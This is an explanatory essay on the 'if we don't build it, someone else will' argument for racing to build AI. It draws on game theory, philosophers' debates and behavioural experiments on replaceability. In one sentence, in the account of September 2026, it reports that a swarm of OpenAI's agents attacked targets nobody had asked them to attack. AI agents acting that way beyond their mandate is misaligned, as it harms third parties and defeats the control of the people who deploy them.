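# Telling sound from self-serving uses of the AI race argument

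## What is the AI race argument, and who uses it?

The AI race argument is any argument for continuing or speeding up AI development on the grounds that rivals will not stop. Founders of AI companies have used it to explain why they build systems they call dangerous, and politicians use it to oppose rules that might slow those companies. It rests on a simpler claim, called the replacement argument, that if we do not build it, someone else will, so our stopping changes little or makes things worse. Here "it" usually means a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Sometimes it means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

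The argument can be right. It is also convenient for anyone who profits from continuing, which is why so many people distrust it.

About ten companies matter to the dispute. On the American side, OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta built the Llama models. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI, the maker of Grok, in March 2023. Microsoft sells the Copilot assistant and has invested heavily in OpenAI. The Chinese developers that come up most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). All four have released models that anyone can download and run.

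### The replacement argument in four steps

1. A rival would build a comparable system soon.
2. The rival would be no more careful than we are, or less careful.
3. Our stopping would not make the rival slow down.
4. So our stopping brings little or no benefit, or does harm.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions about what someone else would do, so they are easy to assert and hard to check. Step 4 gives a developer a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to speed up or to oppose a law that would stop the rival too.

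In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out and then argue against a related but stronger argument, that a country should race to build AGI. They take it to assume that AGI is technically feasible soon; that whoever controls it while others do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control over everyone else; that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some other actor is already racing or probably will.

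They then present the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory in which only the order of the payoffs matters. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gives a country a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So two sensible players both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

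Someone who believes this model has a reason to keep racing if there is no deal. They also have a reason to want an enforceable deal, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. The model takes the rival's choice as given, as step 3 does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with that assumption because they think one country's racing makes the other's more likely. They also dispute the payoffs, arguing that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too.

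Racing might serve a nation's own interest without being good for the world. The moral case for racing requires that the nation's victory would be much better for everyone than its rival's.

### "Another lab will" and "China will"

People who make the argument warn that a rival company or a rival country, China, will build the system, and they switch between the two. An essay that TIME published in 2023 notes that the "we" who must sprint ahead may mean researchers in the West, or only "researchers in a particular lab or company".

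The company and country versions of the argument call for different evidence. When a company talks about a less careful competitor, it means one with weaker testing or looser safeguards, and outsiders can compare what the companies do. The country version is mostly about what a government would do with the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investment firm a16z, for which the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance in it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* warns of a world in which the best models enable "automated repression at scale". Both worries would remain even if a Chinese lab tested its models as thoroughly as any American one. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding such beliefs as articles of faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

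The versions also differ as objections to regulation. A federal statute would bind every American developer at once, so "another lab will do it" is a weak objection to one. "China will" still applies, because Congress cannot govern what DeepSeek does in China. That may be why the country version comes up so often in debates about regulation. OpenAI has argued, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, that rules on copyrighted material would damage American prospects against China. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said a common objection to American AI legislation, that "China will just jump ahead and beat us", was "absolutely correct". He then discussed how the country might legislate and still stay ahead of China.

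### From a private email to a presidential post

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit, with "startup-like compensation" for the staff if it worked, and added that they would obviously support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". OpenAI had been publicly announced by December.

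Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the file of Musk's later lawsuit. The exchange contains most of the replacement argument in a few lines, but Altman didn't defend step 2, as he gave no reason to think that Google would do worse. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders, came closer to defending it in a September 2017 letter in the same collection. They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that they feared it too.

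In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and called this perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed at once and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project, according to the emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Read literally, Musk was worried about theft, which is an awkward reason for building on a larger scale, because a rival can't steal what you haven't developed.

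Anthropic gave a more elaborate rationale for its founding in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). The company predicted that rapid progress would probably continue whether or not anyone preferred a slower transition. It then argued that safety researchers must work on frontier models, which a careful company could not do if it stayed well behind. Its reasons were that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models.

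Anthropic acknowledged that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety-minded research might itself hasten dangerous deployment. The company had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap to the public state of the art had shrunk. This is the replacement argument applied to a single product: a release adds little when others already offer nearly the same thing.

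In Washington, the rival is nearly always China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said when announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than saddle developers with European-style regulation. Two months later, the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

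Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect these and other examples of lobbying and advertising that used China to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The two law professors argue that the whole idea of an AI race is mistaken, because AI competition has no finish line and discoveries leak to followers so fast that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors".

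Then in September 2026 the company heads and the president fell out. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means slowing but not halting the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Hassabis also backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

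The companies still made the race argument, however. Amodei warns in his essay that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reads the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. On that reading, they accepted step 3 for a company acting alone and were looking for an agreement that would make it false. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which could otherwise move ahead.

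President Trump also cited China, but to reject a slowdown outright. On 13 September, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On Truth Social, he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said China would benefit most from an American slowdown (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim.

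### Valid, true, sincere

Much of the September quarrel was about motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and pointed to the product-liability claims they would face after a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but also objected, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine.

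Remarks like these help us judge whether a speaker is sincere, but not whether the argument is valid or its premises are true.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. The replacement argument is nearly valid, but it has a gap, which the TIME essay illustrates with a crowd standing on thin ice and riches on the far shore. One person reasons, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and adds that Bob might go anyway. Even if Bob will run, is clumsier, and won't be held back by others waiting, two runners strain the ice more than one. Step 4 therefore fails if our system adds its own danger to the rival's instead of replacing it. A defender can answer that a careful runner who crosses early will help the others over, but that is a further premise and needs its own support.

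Whether the premises are true depends on evidence about rivals and can change from year to year. The essay *America First* points out a tension in step 3. Some people who say that China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese labs advance by copying from public American models. If the labs do, slowing the American models might slow both countries without a treaty. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the harm in step 4. He thinks the United States could pace AI development without that harm because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the claim that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS".

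A use of the race argument is self-serving when the speaker makes it for his own gain and would make it whether or not its premises were true. Such a speaker can still be right. A lobbyist who cites China because a client pays him to may be describing a real and narrow gap. Sincere speakers can also be mistaken, like an engineer who feared in 2015 that Google was a year away from AGI.

Speakers also don't always know their own motives. In their September 2017 letter, Brockman and Sutskever described the talks over OpenAI's control as possibly the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen, but admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions in those talks. The sums are larger now. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that market pressure works against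 restraint even if the companies' leaders sincerely believe in it.

Arbel and Tokson allow that an arms race may put real pressure on a lab or merely hand it "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. From outside, the two look much alike. What an outsider can use is a test: a question that sincere and self-serving users of the argument would tend to answer differently. Judging the argument, and the people who make it, comes down to these questions:

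- When is "someone else will do it" a good reason, and how often do people use it as an excuse?
- When does a speaker's financial interest count against the argument?
- Can a company lead the field and still be replaceable?
- Did ChatGPT's launch speed up the rivals whose speed OpenAI now cites?
- How far behind American models are Chinese ones, and does the case for racing weaken when they fall further back?
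- Under what conditions have developers said they would stop, and what did they do when they had reason to?
- Do those who cite the race support rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves?
- Do the same tests catch self-serving calls to slow down?

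## When is "someone else will do it" a good reason?

Philosophers were debating the replacement argument in the 1970s, usually with weapons research as the example. The best-known case is in Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says no, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory's work will continue even if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research faster. The older man is offering George the job partly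 because this other chemist's zeal alarms him.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would say George should accept the job, because his family would then have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly than if the laboratory hired the zealot. Williams thinks a utilitarian (a consequentialist who measures outcomes by people's happiness) would find this obvious. On the consequentialist view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility.

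Williams thinks the answer is wrong. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of his. The utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to give it up as soon as other people's plans tip the total against it. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from. The objection doesn't depend on how guilty George would feel, since if taking the job were right, the guilt would be a mistake and a utilitarian could give it little or no weight.

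But Williams doesn't claim that we should always refuse to do harm ourselves. In his second case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He leaves open why the cases differ, though he asks how much it matters that Jim's captives are real people in front of him rather than hypothetical or future ones. An AI developer who fears a catastrophe faces far larger stakes than Jim, but the victims are as hypothetical as George's, so the integrity objection doesn't settle the developer's case.

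Williams's point about blame does apply to the AI race. If Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, a rival's plans may give a developer a reason to build something dangerous, but the developer still chooses to build it.

### When one person's choice makes no difference

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He admits that the excuse "someone else will do it" would also cover a contract killer or a gas-chamber overseer at Bergen-Belsen, since someone will always take the job. But anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument hard to dismiss, so Glover looks for where it goes wrong.

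One mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still lose their entire lunches. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. The same goes for a company whose new model brings the whole field forward by three days, since thirty such releases bring it forward by three months.

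Glover has less faith in the question "What if everyone did that?" If we describe George's choice fully, the question becomes what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for George alone. If we leave out what other people will do, we can get terrible advice. A nuclear power that disarms because everyone should disarm may be the only one that does, and may be destroyed. Glover thinks a consequentialist has to take this risk seriously, and people who reject a one-sided AI pause have the same worry.

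Glover puts more trust in side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful work that the other candidate might never have done. Refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in order to work slowly means years of deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of a life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. Refusals might spread the same way, although he warns that we seldom know where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

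How much these effects matter depends on who is choosing. Glover says an obscure scientist may have almost no influence, while someone like Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. Williams likewise thought George was too private a figure to set a precedent. The head of a leading AI company is much more like Russell than George, because employees, investors and rivals all watch what the company does. The replacement argument could therefore be sound for a junior engineer at the company but not for its chief executive.

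Glover accepts the argument when the side effects are too weak to matter. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that when someone keeps their own hands clean, other people usually suffer for it. He also denies that we must lose our integrity when we overrule a moral feeling. For example, someone disgusted by animal experiments can keep his integrity while deciding that their medical value justifies them. That is a fair reply about passing reactions, but it doesn't answer Williams, who was writing about convictions on which a person has built a life.

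Glover's last conclusion is that when the argument succeeds, it may sometimes be better not to publicise the fact. The class notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) warn that people would use specious versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour.

### Counting the months

George's refusal buys no time, since the other chemist can start at once. Nobody can replace a leading AI developer that quickly. If the leader stops, dangerous systems should arrive later, and safety researchers and governments can use the extra months. How many months they get is roughly

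D = L + s − r

Here D is the delay and L is the lead, the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The term s is the time rivals lose because they no longer have a leader to copy, and r is the time they gain by hiring the leader's staff and winning its investors and customers. If r is larger than L + s, D is negative, and stopping makes the danger arrive sooner.

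Suppose that each month of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by g percentage points. Stopping then leaves the rival's risk minus g × D, while continuing leaves the developer's own risk. Stopping is the safer choice when

g × D > rival's risk − own risk

In this invented example, the rival would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and the leader a 9% risk, and each month of delay removes 0.2 percentage points of risk.

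| Delay (D) | Risk removed (g × D) | Risk if the leader stops | Risk if the leader continues | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6 points | 9.4% | 9% | Continue |
| 5 months | 1.0 point | 9.0% | 9% | No difference |
| 7 months | 1.4 points | 8.6% | 9% | Stop |

A leader with a four-month lead could be right to continue or to stop. If rivals lose one month without a leader to copy and gain two from its staff and money, D is three months and the leader should continue. If they lose four and gain one, D is seven months and it should stop. The result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. For example, if the rival's risk rises to 15%, D must exceed 30 months for stopping to be safer.

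So a developer who wants outsiders to be able to check the argument has to answer several questions, at least with a range:

- How far behind is the nearest rival? Tests of public models give an estimate.
- How much of the rival's speed comes from following the leader? Later sections look at the evidence on both of these.
- Where would the staff, money and customers go? A company that hands its staff to a safety institute has a smaller r than one whose engineers all join the rival.
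- What would anyone do with the extra months? If the answer is nothing, g is zero, and delay has no value for safety.
- How dangerous would the rival's system be, and how dangerous is the developer's own?

Developers tend to say the most about the danger their rivals pose and the least about the danger they pose themselves. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, which proposed building AI before Google did, gave no estimate of either. "They are less careful than we are" isn't a good enough reason either, because the modest delay gained by holding back outweighs a small difference in care.

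### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the leader's system replaces the rival's, but the example of the runners on thin ice showed that this can be false. If the rival builds its system as well, and the two risks are independent, the invented figures give about an 18% chance of catastrophe if the leader continues (1 − 0.91 × 0.90), compared with 10% from the rival's system alone. The leader's system would have to protect everyone well enough to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 1% just to offset the risk it adds, even if stopping caused no delay.

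The formula also covers only one decision, although developers face the same one with every new generation of models. Running a 9% risk five times gives the leader a total risk of about 38%, while running a 10% risk five times gives the rival about 41%. Continuing looks slightly better at every step, but both paths are dreadful, and the formula leaves out the option of an agreement under which neither side takes the risk. Williams admitted that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict the choices on offer, and the formula does the same.

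Rivals may also respond when the leader stops. They might relax, which makes D longer, or hurry to take first place, which makes it shorter. The TIME essay adds that one party's safety work can reduce the risk for everyone. If a careful company invents safeguards that its rivals adopt, it has a reason to stay in business that the formula doesn't include.

Delaying AI also delays its benefits, such as cures for diseases. Suppose we judge a month of lost benefits to be as bad as 0.1 points of catastrophe risk. The net value of each month of delay then falls from 0.2 points to 0.1, so stopping has to delay AI by ten months instead of five to break even. If it would delay AI by only seven, continuing is again the better choice. People who agree on every fact about rivals can still disagree here, because they value present lives and distant risks differently.

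### Is racing anyone's best move?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who also wrote the TIME essay, questions whether AI developers are in a race at all. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes people who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, and so try to build a harmless one first. She thinks trying to prevent such machines from being built at all is an obvious alternative that deserves at least some consideration.

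*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that although many people are plainly building AI as fast as they can, this doesn't make speed the best move for any of them, even from a selfish point of view. Chess champions can compete fiercely and still have the wrong strategy if all the prizes are for checkers. Grace compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling theirs in is a poor reason to pull in yours.

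People use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination. Both conclusions require rivals to have strong reasons to race, and we can't infer those reasons from their speed. Rivals might be mistaken about their own interests, in which case someone could persuade them to stop. But Grace's comparison won't persuade anyone who is confident that the horse holds treasure. A government that thinks its own AI poses almost no danger, and that losing would be very dangerous, has strong reason to hurry. The two sides disagree more about the "own risk" in the formula than about rivals.

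Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is a bad bet even for a country that accepts most of the racers' assumptions. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section and revise its payoffs in three stages.

First, they lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. A race leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger also do little for a developer who can't stop without falling behind. And even perfect control over AI systems wouldn't prevent every disaster, since a country might start a war to keep its enemy from getting AGI first.

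Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A slight lead may not be enough, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Finally they raise the payoff when both countries hold back from 3 to 5, to reflect what cooperation and perhaps deterrence could achieve. Each country's best move is now to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

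Supporters of racing have some good replies. Safety researchers may need frontier models, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI could also slow safety research. The two authors acknowledge this argument, but answer that many of the necessary safeguards are social, like laws and treaties, and that better models can't speed those up much.

The argument also depends mostly on the last change of payoffs. After the second stage, if its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is never worse and sometimes better. Only the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives either country a positive reason to hold back, and that change depends on cooperation being achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to agreements between the Cold War powers, but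 say that estimating the chances of enough cooperation on AI is outside their scope.

They can also rely on their objection to step 3, that one country's racing makes the other's more likely. Suppose the rival will race with 90% probability if we do. With the payoffs from the second stage, racing is worth 1.2 on average, and holding back beats it only if our restraint brings the rival's probability of racing below 60%. With the final payoffs, the threshold is 76%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs deserves much weight, so these percentages are illustrative, but they show how much someone must expect our restraint to change the rival's behavior before holding back makes sense without a deal.

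Step 3 of the replacement argument describes a rival that is certain to race no matter what we do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this case unrealistic. They noted in 2025 that governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, neither of which they would expect in a true race. They therefore take no position on what to do if step 3 is true.

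## Do people use "someone else will do it" as an excuse?

In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, faced a motion in Parliament to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He replied that if Britain stopped selling, other Western countries would happily step in "with nothing like the same compunctions". Andrew Fastow was the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before it went bankrupt in 2001. He said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but added that this "doesn't excuse it".

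Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, mention both men. They accept that a seller with more scruples might do some good by staying in the market, but suspect that people who say so are often making excuses. It's hard to tell from a speech whether someone is making an excuse, but in a laboratory, researchers can make some people replaceable and others not, and count how many in each group behave badly.

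### A mouse or ten euros

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from "Morals and Markets", a 2013 paper in *Science* by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They offered people in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy young mouse. The choice was real, and participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.

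Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of the 36 sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less at least once in ten rounds. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the claim unfounded and argued that readers should interpret the results "in exactly the opposite way". Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected more specifically that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had chosen ten times. They ran a new experiment with students in Zurich, who could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many of the about 100 people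 in each of four conditions were willing to accept 10 francs or less at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, but repetition did. Comparing only 41.2% with 74.5% therefore reproduces the gap Falk and Szech found without showing that bargaining caused it. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who behaved well in one round felt free to take the money in another. Part of the increase comes from judging each person by their least generous round. When the researchers used each person's median round instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, with or without bargaining.

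The bargaining experiments also provide little evidence about the replacement argument. When two people bargain over one mouse, either can save it by refusing to trade, so neither is replaceable. Falk and Szech ran a larger market too, in which the price of a mouse's life fell sharply, but competition can lower prices without changing anyone's morals.

### When refusing saves nothing

Falk and colleagues tested replaceability directly. They put 128 people, mostly undergraduates, into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. This time 58.6% took it, compared with 46.0% of people deciding alone about one mouse. Every group lost all its mice. (Both mouse papers report 124 people deciding alone, 46.0% of whom took the money, so they apparently share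 a control group.)

This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment produced a similar one. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. Of the 120 people in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept it, and no group donated anything. When the groups learned this and chose again, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people deciding alone.

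Were these people making excuses? Not necessarily, because in these experiments the replacement argument was often true. Let c be how bad someone thinks it would be for the mice to die, measured in euros, and let p be the chance that all seven others refuse the money. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money when

p × c ≤ €10

Suppose someone is offered €10 to let eight mice die, and their deaths are as bad to her as losing €50. If she decides alone, refusing is certain to save the mice, so she refuses. Now suppose she is in a group and the mice survive only if everyone refuses. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the others will all refuse, her refusal is worth €5 to her and costs her €10, so she takes the money, even though she cares about the mice as much as before. Glover thought "someone else will do it" could be a good reason when side effects are weak, so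 he would have trouble faulting her.

This reasoning can also spread from person to person. A few people would take the money even if they were deciding alone. Refusing then looks pointless to people who care slightly more about the mice, and once they take the money too, it looks pointless to others. Falk and colleagues estimated from participants' choices that nearly everyone in a group of eight would take the money if they cared only about consequences and had accurate expectations of each other. In groups of three, the same estimates allow three outcomes, in which 14%, 66% or 86% take the money, depending on what people expect of each other. Only a handful of companies build the best AI models, so their expectations of each other could matter in the same way, although these figures come from a model of students' choices about mice.

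By the participants' own estimated values, the average group member ended up as badly off as if they had lost about €65, mostly because they minded the mice dying. If everyone had refused the money, they would have lost nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the group would have done better under a rule that stopped everyone from taking it.

Among people who were certain that refusing the money would save nothing, 17.9% still refused it, as Williams's chemist George refused the weapons job. That share fell when people could see that refusing was futile. In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people chose in turn, knowing what the people before them had done. Of the 153 people who chose after somebody had cancelled the donation, 145 kept the money. People choosing first had no earlier choices to point to, and 43.3% of them kept it, about the same as people deciding alone. In a second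 round, after most had seen their group's donation fail, 76.7% of them kept it.

If the participants had been fooling themselves, we'd expect them to underestimate how much their refusal could achieve. Falk and colleagues checked this by paying 87 outsiders to predict how the charity groups would behave. On average, participants thought their own choice slightly more likely to matter than the outsiders did. Both greatly overestimated the chance, which was close to zero. The experiment shows that people behave worse when they think they are replaceable, but gives no sign that they exaggerate how replaceable they are.

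### Changing the words but not the facts

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied whether people justify selfish choices with the "replacement excuse", the argument that "if I don't do it, someone else will". An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, reported that participants didn't use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act as immoral. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could step in. The 2023 version is more cautious and describes the data only as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

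The caution seems wise. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) contrasts this result with a 2024 market experiment by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in which moral restraint disappeared when people were replaceable, even though participants agreed that their behavior violated a norm.

If norms do help, AI developers have less protection than the students in Zurich. In a separate survey, 61 of 62 students there expected their peers to call it socially inappropriate to take 20 francs at a leprosy patient's expense. There is no such agreement about training a larger AI model, which many people regard as a service to humanity.

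Danzer and Holzmann came closest to isolating the excuse, because they varied what people were told about a choice while keeping the choice the same. In early 2025 they surveyed a representative sample of about 2,400 Germans, who chose between a cheaper option with high carbon emissions and a cleaner, more expensive one. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more. They randomly picked a fifth of the participants and carried out one of each person's choices, either paying them the saving or donating to a climate charity.

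Some participants read only neutral facts, for example that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision. Others read the same facts plus a replacement excuse, that the flight would leave anyway and someone else might take the seat. Another group read that the seat might stay empty, which the researchers call a waste excuse.

The neutral facts alone had no significant effect. People who read the replacement excuse were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing. They were also 5.4 points more likely to choose an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The excuse had no clear effect on whether they bought apples from New Zealand or Germany. The waste excuse had a larger effect on flight choice, raising the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points.

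One excuse is that somebody else will take the seat, and the other is that nobody will. They contradict each other, yet both made people more likely to fly. The waste excuse also made people expect more of the other participants to choose the flight, when it should have made them expect fewer. Danzer and Holzmann think this could be a sign that people distorted their beliefs. Their draft is preliminary and the effects are modest, but this is better evidence of excuse-making than the mouse experiment, because the consequences of flying were the same whichever sentence people read.

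*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports a further experiment in which either one or two customers bought from a market. With two, one customer could buy what the other left, and total emissions were higher. This seems to have happened because customers actually replaced each other, not because they expected to be replaced. People in the two-customer markets were also no more supportive of a carbon price, which would have restrained both customers. Compared with people in the one-customer markets, their support was five points lower when the revenue went to the general state budget and about the same when it went elsewhere.

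None of these experiments tested AI executives. Participants in the laboratory experiments were mostly students, typically with about €10 at stake, and the sums in the German survey were also small. An executive may have billions at stake, which could make an excuse more tempting, but also has a public reputation to protect and years to think. Abellan notes in *If I don't buy it, someone else will* that most research on replaceability has taken place outside markets, whereas AI companies compete for customers.

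The conditions in the experiments were also unusually favourable to the replacement argument. If one person took the money, everyone else's refusal had no effect, and the participants couldn't talk to each other. In contrast, a leading developer that stops may still delay dangerous systems by some months, and its chief executive can phone the rivals and propose a deal.

### Lying and believing a convenient thing

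Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes influence how they look for and weigh evidence. Ziva Kunda argued in her 1990 review, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would seem reasonable to someone with no stake in the matter.

"I'll build this dangerous thing because I want to be rich" doesn't meet that requirement, but "If I don't build it, someone less careful will" easily does. Serious philosophers have defended arguments like the second. It's hard to check and often partly true, since AI companies do have rivals. It also lets the speaker feel responsible while doing what he wanted to do anyway.

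People can protect a convenient belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, people dividing money could choose whether to find out how their decision would affect the other person. Many chose not to, and selfish choices became more common. Holzmann describes this as using "moral wiggle room" to act selfishly while keeping a positive self-image. An AI developer has similar wiggle room if it never estimates how many months of delay its withdrawal would cause.

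People can make self-serving use of the race argument by lying or by deceiving themselves. Suppose a chief executive privately thinks the nearest rival is three years behind, but lies to Congress that it's three months behind. Another chief executive might sincerely believe the three-month figure, but she is deceiving herself if she got there by accepting every alarming report about the rival and looking for flaws in every reassuring one.

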